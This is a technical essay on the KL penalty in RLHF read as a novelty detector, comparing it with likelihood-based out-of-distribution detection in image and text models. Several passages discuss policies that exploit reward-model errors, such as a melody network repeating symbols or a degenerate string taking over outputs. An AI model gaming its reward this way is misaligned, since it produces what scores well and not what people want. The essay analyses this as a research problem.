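# The KL penalty in RLHF as a novelty detector, and whether the failures of likelihood-based detection carry over

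## The KL penalty and likelihood-based novelty detection

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on preferences that people can express but cannot easily write down as a rule. People compare pairs of outputs, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict which output a person would prefer. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its outputs score well. Most implementations also subtract a penalty from the score when the language model departs from a frozen copy of itself. This KL penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

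A common argument for the KL penalty is that a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training text. On this argument, the penalty acts as a novelty detector, a method for deciding whether an item comes from outside a model's training distribution. The classic method uses likelihood, and its failures are well documented. Whether the penalty shares those failures depends on what it computes.

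### The objective

The policy, written π, is the language model being trained. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible output y. The frozen copy is the reference model, π_ref.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied RLHF to summaries of Reddit posts. Their labelers read a post and chose the better of two summaries, and the reward model r learned to minimise

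loss = −E[log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))]

where y₁ is the summary the labeler preferred and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The difference between two scores is therefore the reward model's estimate of the log odds that a person prefers one summary to the other. They then trained the policy to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

with the expectation running over prompts and over outputs that the policy itself generates. The coefficient β sets how much reward one nat of divergence costs. A nat is the unit of information when logarithms are natural: an event of probability 1/e carries one nat.

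The divergence for a given prompt is

KL(π‖π_ref) = E[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)], with y drawn from π.

The quantity inside the brackets is the log-ratio of the output y. Language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the log-probability of an output is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and the log-ratio is a sum too. Write h_t for the prompt and everything before token t:

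log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) = Σ_t [log π(y_t|h_t) − log π_ref(y_t|h_t)].

If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the reference model gives it 0.3, that token adds log 3, or about 1.10 nats. A token with probability 0.2 under the policy and 0.4 under the reference model subtracts 0.69 nats. The total for one output can therefore be negative. The divergence is the average of these totals over everything the policy might produce, and it is never negative.

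There are far too many possible outputs to compute that average exactly, so training code estimates it from samples. Lambert describes the procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The policy generates an output, both models compute the probability of each token in it, and the code sums the log-probabilities for each model and takes the difference. This difference is a one-sample estimate of the divergence, which is correct on average but noisy for any single output. Lambert describes a KL penalty of this kind as the most popular regularizer in RLHF implementations as of 2026.

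### Why developers added the penalty

The penalty predates learned reward models for text. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) used it on melodies in *Sequence Tutor*. They trained a recurrent network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note, then improved it by reinforcement learning against a reward made of hand-written rules of music theory, such as staying in key and resolving leaps. A frozen copy of the original network supplied the reference probabilities. They used the penalty because they distrusted the reward in general. They wrote that hand-crafted rewards often "cannot be fully trusted", though the data alone did not teach the network enough structure. They had no learned reward model, so they had no notion of a region where the reward had been checked.

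They did measure drift by likelihood, however. A network trained only on the music rules ended up producing notes with an average log-probability of −3.65 under the frozen copy, about what choosing randomly among the 38 possible actions would give. The average stayed higher for every network whose training also used the frozen copy.

Their second experiment, on strings that encode drug-like molecules, gave an early hint of a problem. The network could raise its reward by repeating a single nitrogen symbol or writing long chains of carbon, so Jaques and colleagues explicitly penalized both. The trained network still produced simpler, more carbon-heavy molecules than the original network did. They attributed this partly to carbon's high probability under the reference distribution.

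*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) introduced the argument about reward models. It replaced hand-written rules with a reward model, r, fitted to human choices. At the start of training, every text the labelers compared came from the reference model, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Ziegler and colleagues reasoned that if the policy moved far from the reference model, the reward model would have to score text unlike anything in its training data. They used the penalty to stop the policy "moving too far from the range where r is valid". They also tried an alternative, which was to keep collecting labels on the policy's current outputs and refit the reward model.

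For some tasks, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to reach a chosen total KL divergence, because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. For 24-token continuations, the target was 6 nats (0.25 per token) when labelers rewarded vivid description and 10 nats (about 0.42 per token) when they rewarded positive sentiment.

Stiennon and colleagues repeated the argument a year later, writing that the KL term keeps the policy from producing outputs "too different from those that the reward model has seen during training". By 2024 this had become the standard explanation. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes the penalty as a guard against policies that exploit imperfections in the reward model and generate nonsense.

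Both OpenAI teams also used the penalty to keep the policy's outputs varied. In Ziegler and colleagues' style experiments, it was also part of the task definition, because labelers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. A penalty can serve these purposes well and still be a poor novelty detector.

### The assumption behind the novelty reading

Using the penalty as a novelty check assumes that the outputs likely under the reference model are the ones on which the reward model is accurate. This is reasonable for the first round of Ziegler and colleagues' training, where the labeled data match the reference distribution, but it holds less well in other setups. Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries from the current policy, the initial policy, human writers and various baselines, so their reward model learned from a wider range of text than the reference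 model would produce. When developers retrain the reward model on new policy outputs, the range of text it covers changes, while the reference model may stay the same. Lambert notes that the reference model can also be a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning, in which case the reference has changed too.

A sample near the reference isn't guaranteed an accurate score either. A reward model is trained on tens of thousands of comparisons, while the reference model spreads its probability over vastly more strings, so the region where the reward was validated is rather patchy. The labels are also noisy. When Ziegler and colleagues picked the best of four texts, their choices matched the hired labelers' 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries, where chance would give 25%. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues took more care and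 reached 77% agreement between labelers and researchers on pairs.

### Bishop's proposal

Likelihood-based novelty detection began with a similar worry about a different kind of model. Bishop's 1994 paper *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* examined neural networks in industry, where users needed assurance that a trained network would stay reliable in routine operation. Bishop identified inputs that differ significantly from the training data as an important source of errors, proposed a quantitative measure of novelty, and demonstrated it on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines.

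Likelihood-based novelty detection fits a density model p, which estimates how probable each possible input is, to the training inputs. It then flags any new input whose likelihood p(x) falls below a threshold. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) describes the expectation that a good enough approximation to the training distribution will give foreign inputs a low likelihood.

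*Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) explains Bishop's statistical justification for the threshold. Bishop treated the problem as a choice between two hypotheses, that the input came from the training distribution or that it came from some other distribution. The best test compares the input's probability under each. Since the other distribution is unknown, Bishop assumed its density was constant over a large area. Dividing by a constant doesn't change how inputs are ranked, so the test reduces to a threshold on p(x).

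*Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) cites one early success of likelihood-based detection, in which a density model fitted to four classes of data detected a fifth. The inputs had only 16 dimensions, and the paper suggests that the success may have been a coincidence or an effect of the low dimension. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues objected to the presumption, which they traced to Bishop, that familiar inputs lie where the density is high. They argued that familiar inputs lie in the typical set, the collection of items that a distribution tends to produce, which need not include its single most probable item.

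Applied to RLHF, Bishop's rule would use π_ref as the density model. An output would count as novel when its likelihood under π_ref was low enough that its surprisal, −log π_ref(y|x), exceeded some threshold.

### Surprisal minus entropy

The KL penalty contains that check and something else besides. Splitting the average log-ratio into its two terms gives

KL(π‖π_ref) = E[−log π_ref(y|x)] − H(π), with y drawn from π.

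The first term is the average surprisal of the policy's outputs under the reference model, and it is the only part that resembles Bishop's rule. The second, H(π) = E[−log π(y|x)], is the policy's entropy, the average surprisal of its outputs under the policy itself, which measures how varied they are. Entropy is subtracted from the first term, so for a given surprisal under the reference model, more varied outputs get a smaller penalty.

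When the policy equals the reference model, the two terms cancel. A fairly long, ordinary answer may have a surprisal of 60 nats because there are so many ways to phrase it, but the policy is not penalized for producing such answers in the same proportions as the reference model. If the policy instead gives one fixed answer every time, its entropy is zero and it is penalized for the full surprisal of that answer.

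Zhang and Wischik give a toy example in which the two parts of the KL divergence, average surprisal and entropy, differ widely. The density model is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the foreign data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and a small standard deviation, say 0.1. The foreign points all sit near the peak of the model's density. Their average surprisal is 0.92 nats, against 1.42 for the model's own samples, so a likelihood threshold rates them as more familiar than those samples. Zhang and Wischik point out that this is basic probability, not a paradox. The entropy of the narrow distribution is −0.88 nats (entropies of continuous variables can be negative), so the KL divergence is 0.92 + 0.88, or 1.81 nats before rounding the terms. As the foreign data become narrower, the divergence grows without limit while the average surprisal keeps falling.

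So the entropy term can catch a shift that likelihood misses, but it measures how narrow the policy is, which is different from how novel its outputs are. A policy that always gives the same excellent, familiar answer gets the same penalty as one that always gives a bad answer of equal surprisal. Subtracting entropy can also hide unfamiliar text. Suppose the reference model's answers average 60 nats of surprisal, and a policy produces answers that average 70 nats with an entropy of 65. A surprisal threshold of 65 nats would flag many of the policy's outputs, but the KL divergence is only 5 nats, less than Ziegler and colleagues allowed for a couple of dozen tokens.

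Jaques and colleagues compared the two versions. One of their training methods added only log π_ref to the reward, a pure likelihood penalty, and they noted that the best policy under it is deterministic and always picks the highest-valued note. Subtracting log π as well gave the full KL objective, which makes the optimal policy random again. In a listening test with 192 ratings, people preferred melodies from both methods to those of the original network, and there was no significant difference between the likelihood-only method and the better of the two KL methods. However, the likelihood-only network was also random in practice, because its notes were sampled in proportion to the exponential of their learned values, so the result doesn't establish that entropy hardly matters.

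### The optimal policy

The objective has an exact solution, which shows what the penalty does to a policy that optimizes perfectly. For a fixed prompt, rewrite the objective as a single average over the policy's outputs:

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref) = −β E[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) − r(x, y)/β].

Define a new distribution by reweighting the reference model:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

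where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and substituting turns the objective into

β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*. The optimal policy is therefore π*, which is the reference model with each output's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then renormalized.

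The multiplier is large at the settings developers have used. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward to have a variance of one on the reference model's outputs, and set β to 0.1 for summaries of news articles. At the optimum, an advantage of one standard deviation in reward multiplies an output's odds against a competitor by e^10, about 22,000. For Reddit posts they used 0.03, which gives a factor of about 300 trillion. Their trained policies did not fully reach the optimum. On a sentiment task where they could estimate the optimum by reweighting many samples, a significant gap remained after two million training continuations, and more training mostly closed it.

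Rearranging the formula gives the log-ratio of any output under the optimal policy, r(x, y)/β − log Z(x), which doesn't depend on the output's surprisal. Two outputs with the same reward for the same prompt therefore have the same log-ratio, even if the reference model rates one a million times less probable than the other. The reference probabilities still affect how often each output appears, because the optimal policy preserves those million-to-one odds. But the penalty on an individual output is determined by its reward, so it gives no information about the output's familiarity beyond what the reward provides.

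Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, a distribution over texts before anyone has consulted the reward. The factor exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. To make this precise for β = 1 they introduce a yes-or-no variable O, for "optimal", and set the probability of O = 1 given a text y to exp(r(y)), which requires rewards that are never positive. Conditioning the prior on O = 1 then yields π*. For any policy, moreover,

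log p(O = 1) ≥ E[r(y)] − KL(π‖π_ref)

and the right-hand side is the RLHF objective. Training raises a lower bound on the log-probability of the evidence, and the bound is tight when the policy matches the posterior. Statisticians know the procedure as variational inference.

The Bayesian and novelty readings differ on why the KL penalty is needed. If the penalty is a novelty check, a reward model that was accurate everywhere would make it unnecessary. Korbak and colleagues argue that it would still be needed, because without it the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring outputs. They consider this collapse a fault even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They concede that one might want only the single best output for tasks such as translation or summarization, but they see benefits in keeping the full distribution there too.

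They also take the reward model as given, and list its vulnerability to adversarial examples (inputs that exploit its errors) as a limitation outside their argument. This matches the formula, where the evidence enters as exp(r/β) with the same β for every output, regardless of how many similar texts the reward model learned from. A statistician who doubted an instrument outside its tested range would give its readings less weight there. The KL penalty doesn't do this, so any protection it offers against a wrong score comes from the output's prior probability.

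### How the penalty differs from a threshold

A threshold detector classifies each item separately, while the KL penalty is an average with no threshold. Suppose a policy gives probability 0.001 to a string with a log-ratio of 20 nats. A detector could flag the string every time it appeared. The string contributes 0.02 nats to the KL divergence, which at β = 0.1 is a penalty of 0.002 in units of reward.

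Entropy is another difference, and it cuts both ways, as the examples above suggest. It adds a charge for outputs that are probable but monotonous, and it lowers the charge for outputs that are improbable but diverse. (The log-ratio has the form of a likelihood ratio, the kind of test that Zhang and Wischik favor over plain density, with the policy in the place of the unknown other distribution.)

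The items being scored also come from different sources. Researchers usually test a novelty detector on a second dataset collected for other purposes. The KL penalty scores outputs from a policy in training, and the training algorithm searches for outputs that combine a high reward-model score with a low log-ratio. If some text is both probable under the reference model and overrated by the reward model, this search favors it. A weakness that lowers a detector's accuracy by a few percentage points on a fixed dataset could therefore matter far more during training, or training could move the policy toward outputs where the weakness never comes up.

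Likelihood-based novelty detectors miss some novel items and flag some familiar ones. Does a KL penalty make the same mistakes?

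## Image models that rate unfamiliar pictures as more probable than their training data

Bishop's rule works only if a density model gives unfamiliar inputs a low likelihood. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found image models that do the opposite. They trained the models on CIFAR-10, which contains small color photographs of things like dogs, trucks and horses. The models gave higher likelihoods to images from SVHN, a set of street-view photographs of house numbers, than to their own training images.

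Three kinds of image model rated unfamiliar pictures as more probable than their training data. Glow is a normalizing flow. It maps each image through an invertible function to a point in a normal distribution, and computes the image's density from that point and from how much the function stretches the space around the image. A variational autoencoder generates images from a compressed code. PixelCNN is the closest of the three to a language model, because it predicts each pixel from the pixels before it, much as a language model predicts tokens. It assigns probabilities to discrete pixel values, so the failure does not depend on continuous densities.

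Nalisnick and colleagues reported likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is an image's surprisal in bits divided by the number of values that make it up. A lower figure means a more probable image. Each image has 3,072 values in CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and 784 in the two grayscale datasets included in their Glow results, FashionMNIST (clothing) and MNIST (handwritten digits).

| Glow trained on | Tested on | Bits per dimension |
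|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, held-out images | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN, held-out images | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, held-out images | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |
| MNIST | MNIST, held-out images | 1.262 |

The gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN under the first model is about 3,300 bits, or 2,290 nats, per image. The whole range of SVHN scores was shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few odd images did not cause the gap. It was present throughout training, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models left it almost unchanged. Images of a single flat color had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension. However, a Glow model trained on SVHN does not give CIFAR-10 the higher likelihood.

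A likelihood threshold can do much worse than guessing at detecting unfamiliar images. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image gets a higher likelihood than a randomly chosen foreign one, so guessing scores 0.5. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, describe scores below 0.1 when CIFAR-10 is the familiar dataset and SVHN the foreign one. Their own flow scored 0.0256, so it gave the SVHN image the higher likelihood about 97% of the time. With the datasets swapped, it scored 0.9967. Architecture also matters, since the same type of flow scored 0.88 on FashionMNIST against MNIST, a pair for which Glow gives the foreign dataset, MNIST, the higher average likelihood.

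Nalisnick and colleagues pointed out in their 2019 paper on typicality that samples from the CIFAR-10 model never look like house numbers, even though the model assigns house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images.

### Local pixel patterns

There is fairly good evidence that unfamiliar pictures get high likelihoods because most of an image's likelihood depends on how well the model predicts each pixel from its neighbors. A model that has learned to do this on one set of pictures can do it on nearly any other.

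Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) examined the layers of these flows in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*. The layers hide part of an image and predict it from the rest, and the likelihood is high when the predictions are accurate. In a flow trained only on clothing, the layers also predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits well. When the researchers hid the whole top or bottom half of the image, the first layer did badly, but the later layers reconstructed even the digits almost perfectly, because earlier layers had copied information about the hidden half into the visible half.

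Flows can separate the datasets: Kirichenko and colleagues explicitly trained one to give one dataset a high likelihood and the other a low one. Ordinary training only raises the likelihood of the training images. Any model short of the theoretical optimum also assigns some probability to other images, and the training objective has the same value wherever that probability goes. The architecture therefore determines which images receive it, and these architectures favor pictures with smooth local structure.

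Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021), in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, measured how much local structure contributes to an image model's likelihoods. They built a PixelCNN that could use only pixels within three rows or columns of the one it was predicting. Its samples were consistent from one pixel to the next but had no clear content. After training on CIFAR-10, this local model and a full PixelCNN both scored 2.13 bits per dimension on SVHN. On CIFAR-10, the local model scored 3.25 and the full one 3.12. Using pixels outside the small window therefore improved the CIFAR-10 score by 0.13 bits per dimension, about an eighth of the full model's gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

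Nalisnick and colleagues had already predicted the direction of the gap from pixel statistics, using a simplified version of Glow. SVHN images have about the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them, so SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, as they put it. The calculation is a rough approximation, but it also implies that reducing the contrast of images should raise their likelihood. They tested this, and the likelihood rose for both datasets.

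### The typical set

None of this explains why the model never draws a house number. Nalisnick and colleagues explained it by the typical set. For a single item x, the typical set of a distribution p contains the items whose surprisal is close to the entropy:

|−log p(x) − H(p)| ≤ ε

where ε is a small tolerance.

Typical samples from a distribution can lie far from the region of highest density. A normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, with standard deviation 1 in each, is densest at its center, but almost every sample lies about √3072, or 55, units away, where the log-density is about 1,536 nats lower. If the center is an all-gray image, samples almost never look gray. This happens because there is so much more space at that distance that it outweighs the lower density.

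The same thing happens with discrete sequences. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and someone flips it 100 times. The most probable sequence is all heads, with a probability of about 0.00003. Any particular sequence with ten tails has a probability of about eight in a quadrillion, but there are 17 trillion such sequences, so exactly ten tails comes up 13% of the time. A likelihood threshold ranks all heads as the least novel result, even though most people who saw it would suspect something was wrong with the coin.

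Nalisnick and colleagues turned the definition into a test that flags a batch of inputs if its average surprisal is too far above or below the model's entropy, whereas Bishop's threshold flags only high surprisal. The test caught several of the failures from the 2018 paper, but it cannot detect unfamiliar images whose surprisal matches that of the training data. In Kim and Yoon's comparison, a typicality score of this kind reached an AUROC of 0.89 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN but only 0.36 on CIFAR-10 against CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs.

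Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019) argue in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* that unfamiliar inputs may even fall inside the typical set. A flow usually maps images to a normal distribution with one peak, while real datasets often form separate clusters, such as shoes and shirts. A continuous map can't split one cluster into two, so it leaves some density between them. In a two-dimensional demonstration, points in the gap between two clusters had an average log-likelihood of −4.87, not far below the data's −3.25. Replacing the single peak with two lowered the gap's average to −40.11. Separation between clusters is probably a minor factor for images, because models that Kamoi and Kobayashi trained on a single class of clothing still gave high likelihoods to digits.

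### Poor fit or little mass

The typical-set explanation is compatible with an accurate model, but the model may instead be wrong about house numbers. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, 2021) reviews a 2021 paper in which Zhang and others argue that poor fit is the most likely cause. Their argument assumes that the real distribution behind CIFAR-10 contains no house numbers. A perfect model would then give house numbers a density of zero, so actual models, which give them a high density, must be misestimating something.

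*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) also attributes the failures to the models. It gives a one-dimensional example in which the best-fitting normal curve peaks at zero, a value that is highly atypical of the data. Even the best fit gives misleading likelihoods because a normal curve is the wrong shape for the data. By contrast, *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) reports that a generalized typical-set test works well with the same kinds of model in the settings where likelihood had failed, and concludes that the earlier failures are not "unequivocal evidence of model miscalibration".

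Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* that the error in a model's fit can be confined to a region so thin that it has almost no effect on what the model generates. Probability mass is roughly density times volume, so a region with very high density can have negligible mass if its volume is tiny enough, and the model will almost never generate a sample from it.

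Their example is a three-dimensional density made of two normal distributions, far apart. The first stands for the training data. It has weight 1 − δ and is wide in two directions (standard deviation σ) and thin in the third (standard deviation ε). The second stands for the foreign data. It has a small weight δ, and it is wide in only one direction and thin in the other two. The density at the peak of each is proportional to its weight divided by the product of its three standard deviations:

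- training data: (1 − δ) / (σ²ε)
- foreign data: δ / (σε²)

When δ is small, the foreign peak is higher if ε is less than about σδ. With σ = 1, δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.0001, the foreign peak is ten times as dense as the training data's peak, yet only one sample in a thousand comes from the foreign part. Making ε smaller raises the foreign peak's density without limit, while the foreign part's mass stays at 0.001.

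Local intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which data can vary around a point. It is 2 for the first distribution and 1 for the second. Differences in this dimension explain why models give high density to unfamiliar images that are simpler than their training data, but not to more complex ones. Simple images vary in fewer directions, so a model can give them high density while assigning them almost no probability mass. If it gave a similarly high density to more complex images, they would take up a lot of mass and the model would start generating them. Kamkari and colleagues used this to build a detector that accepts an input as familiar only if both its likelihood and its local intrinsic dimension are high. It matched or beat the best results from other methods that used the same underlying models.

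They do not claim to explain why the thin, dense region contains house numbers in particular. They attribute that to the local pixel patterns that Kirichenko and colleagues found. The two explanations complement each other. Shared local patterns give simple unfamiliar images a high density, and the small volume around those images keeps them out of the model's samples. Poor fit therefore also contributes, but this kind barely affects the training objective, so better training of the same sort may not remove it.

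### A perfect density model

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that a density threshold can fail even when the model fits the data perfectly. The same image can be stored in many reversible formats that hold the same information. With a perfect model, they reason, the choice of format should not decide whether an image counts as an anomaly, but for density-based detectors it does. In one dimension, for example, if a new coordinate stretches the region around a point tenfold, the density there drops to a tenth. The probability of the region is unchanged, because the same samples still fall in it.

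An extreme version replaces each value by its cumulative probability, the chance that a sample falls below it. In these coordinates the data are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and every point has the same density, so a likelihood threshold can't distinguish between points and a typicality test passes all of them. Le Lan and Dinh also show how to build a reversible change of coordinates that gives the points any density ranking. Such coordinates are contrived, and in practice people use ordinary pixel values, so the argument doesn't explain the SVHN result. But it does show that density-based detection depends on an assumption about the choice of coordinates, which its users rarely state. The argument applies only to continuous inputs, because relabeling discrete strings doesn't change their probabilities.

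The other argument does cover discrete data, and it leads back to the KL penalty. For data from a distribution Q and a model p, Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem write the average log-likelihood as

E[log p(x)] = −KL(Q‖p) − H(Q), with x drawn from Q.

The KL divergence of a dataset from a model is the dataset's average surprisal under the model minus the dataset's entropy. Average log-likelihood is therefore the negative of the sum of the entropy and the KL divergence. Simple images have low entropy, so a dataset of them can have a higher average log-likelihood than the training data even if the model is perfect and their KL divergence from it is large.

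Kim and Yoon tested the role of entropy by adding random noise, which raises entropy, to the SVHN images and scoring them with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. With very little noise, detection failed as usual. Once the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.01 (pixel values run from 0 to 1), the AUROC was close to 1. The images still showed house numbers, so their subject had little to do with the change in detection.

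### What the penalty would charge for house numbers

Unlike a likelihood detector, the KL penalty includes the entropy of the incoming data. If the CIFAR-10 Glow model were the reference model, and training had produced a policy whose outputs were distributed exactly like SVHN images, how large would the penalty be?

The published figures let us estimate a lower bound on the KL divergence between SVHN and the reference model. The average surprisal of SVHN under the reference model is 2.389 bits per dimension. The entropy of SVHN is unknown, but no model can achieve an average surprisal below it, and the Glow model trained on SVHN achieves 2.057. The KL divergence is therefore at least about 0.332 bits per dimension, or about 1,020 bits (707 nats) per image. The same calculation for a FashionMNIST reference model and a policy that produces MNIST digits gives at least 310 nats. The KL penalty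 would therefore be large in both cases, even though the reference model rates the unfamiliar images as more probable than its training data.

The coordinate problem also disappears, because a change of coordinates multiplies the policy's density and the reference density at each point by the same factor, which cancels in the log-ratio. In Kamkari and colleagues' example, a policy that samples only from the foreign part has a KL divergence of log(1/δ) from the reference, or 6.9 nats when δ is 0.001, regardless of the height of the foreign peak.

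Part of the failure does carry over, because among policies that always produce the same image, one that repeats a degenerate image is penalized less. The KL divergence for such a policy is the full surprisal of its image. For a flat-colored image at 0.589 bits per dimension, that would be roughly 1,250 nats, compared with about 7,380 for an average CIFAR-10 test photograph. These figures are approximations for discrete pixel values, since Glow works with continuous densities.

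### A string with too much probability

For an example with text, suppose the reference model produces a degenerate string D with probability 0.001 and each of 999,000 ordinary strings with probability 0.000001, which adds up to 1. A likelihood detector ranks D as the least novel string because it is a thousand times as probable as any other.

The penalty depends on what the policy does with these strings. The table gives the cost of several policies in nats.

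| Policy | Average surprisal | Entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always D | 6.9 | 0 | 6.9 |
| Always the same ordinary string | 13.8 | 0 | 13.8 |
| All ordinary strings equally | 13.8 | 13.8 | 0.001 |
| D half the time, otherwise any ordinary string | 10.4 | 7.6 | 2.8 |

A policy that always emits D has only half the average surprisal of one that samples all the ordinary strings, but its KL penalty is nearly 7,000 times as large. So always emitting D does not minimize the penalty. The penalty is still smaller for repeating D than for repeating a single ordinary string, which is the same effect that remained with the flat-colored images.

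The log-ratio of D also changes during training, while its likelihood under the reference model stays fixed. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so D has a log-ratio of zero. When the policy emits D half the time, the log-ratio is log(0.5/0.001), or 6.2 nats. The penalty comes from the policy emitting D more often than the reference model would.

Whether the charge is large enough depends on the reward. Suppose all the ordinary strings have the same reward and D's reward is higher by A. In the optimal policy, the odds of D against everything else are

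(0.001 / 0.999) × exp(A/β)

and D takes up half the output when A reaches β log 999, or about 6.9β. The change is quite sudden. D has about 9% of the output when A is 4.6β and 91% when it is 9.2β. One ordinary string with the same kind of advantage would need 13.8β to take up half the output, so its high reference probability halves the reward advantage that D needs.

The reward error needed for this is small at realistic settings. With Ziegler and colleagues' reward scale and their β of 0.1, D makes up half the output if the reward model overrates it by 0.69 standard deviations. At their lower β of 0.03, 0.21 standard deviations is enough.

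### The least that a shift can cost

The example generalizes to any set of outputs. Let S be a set, such as all the outputs on some unfamiliar subject. Let q be its mass, the total probability that the reference model gives it, and let p be the share of the policy's outputs that fall in it. Then

KL(π‖π_ref) ≥ p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The bound holds because the full divergence is the sum of three terms. The first is the right-hand side, which measures the change in how often the output falls in S. The second is p times the divergence between the two models' distributions within S, and the third is (1 − p) times the divergence between their distributions outside it. The second and third terms can't be negative. Both are zero if the policy keeps the reference model's relative proportions inside S and outside it, and the full divergence then equals the right-hand side.

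If the reference model produces outputs in S once in a million samples and the policy produces them half the time, then q = 0.000001, p = 0.5, and the KL divergence is at least 6.2 nats. If the policy produces only outputs in S, the divergence is at least log(1/q), or 13.8 nats. These bounds depend on the total probability of S under each model, not on the number of strings in S or the probability of any one string. The failure of the image detectors therefore does not carry over unchanged. A policy that often produces unfamiliar pictures can incur a large KL penalty even if those pictures have a high density under the reference model, as long as the reference model rarely produces them.

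Text also differs from images treated as continuous in that a single string has probability mass, while a point in a continuous space has none, however high the density there. If the reference model gives a string a probability of 0.001, it will turn up about once in a thousand samples. A string therefore cannot have a high probability and negligible mass, in the way that a point in Kamkari and colleagues' example has a high density and negligible mass. A long string can still be the most probable one and almost never appear, like the run of 100 heads. The KL penalty for always producing such a string is its surprisal, which is 10.5 nats for the run of heads.

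The bound is only as useful as the estimate of q, and finding no samples in S is rather weak evidence that q is small. If someone draws 10,000 outputs from the reference model and none fall in S, q could still be as high as 0.0003 at 95% confidence. For a policy that moves all its output into S, the bound then guarantees a KL divergence of only 8.1 nats.

The KL penalty can also be small when only a small share of the policy's outputs falls in S. With q at one in a million, the KL divergence can be as low as 1.1 nats for a policy that puts 10% of its outputs in S, and 0.08 nats for one that puts 1% there. At β = 0.1, the second policy can lose as little as 0.008 in reward for producing unfamiliar text 10,000 times as often as the reference model does.

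Ziegler and colleagues' looser target, 10 nats over 24 tokens, would let a policy put about three quarters of its output in that one-in-a-million set. Longer outputs allow larger shifts at the same rate per token. Even their tighter rate of 0.25 nats per token would allow 125 nats over 500 tokens, enough for a policy to put all its output in a set with a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁴ under the reference model.

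## Text models whose perplexity misses a change of domain

Researchers have also used likelihood to detect unfamiliar text, usually in the form of perplexity. For a text y of T tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ_t log p(y_t|h_t))

which is the exponential of the average surprisal per token. A perplexity of 8 corresponds to 2.08 nats per token, the same uncertainty as an even choice among eight tokens. The average is over tokens because each extra token lowers the probability of the whole text. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, also tried the probability of the whole text as a novelty score and found it highly sensitive to length.

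Perplexity carries some information about familiarity. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that the language model OLMo's perplexity on a statement correlates strongly with how often the statement's short word sequences occur in OLMo's training corpus. Arora and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on one collection of human-written text and used its perplexity to pick out text from another. Over twelve changes of domain, such as from movie reviews to business reviews, the AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. It was only 0.60 when the unfamiliar texts were news stories from the same outlet in categories missing from the training data.

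### Summaries and translations

Perplexity was much worse at detecting a change of domain when the model had written the text itself. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a summarization model on xsum, a collection of BBC articles with short summaries. The summaries it then wrote of CNN and Daily Mail articles tended to have lower perplexity than those it wrote of BBC articles, so perplexity would tend to rank the unfamiliar articles as more familiar. They also trained an English–French translation model, whose perplexities for familiar and unfamiliar domains overlapped even more.

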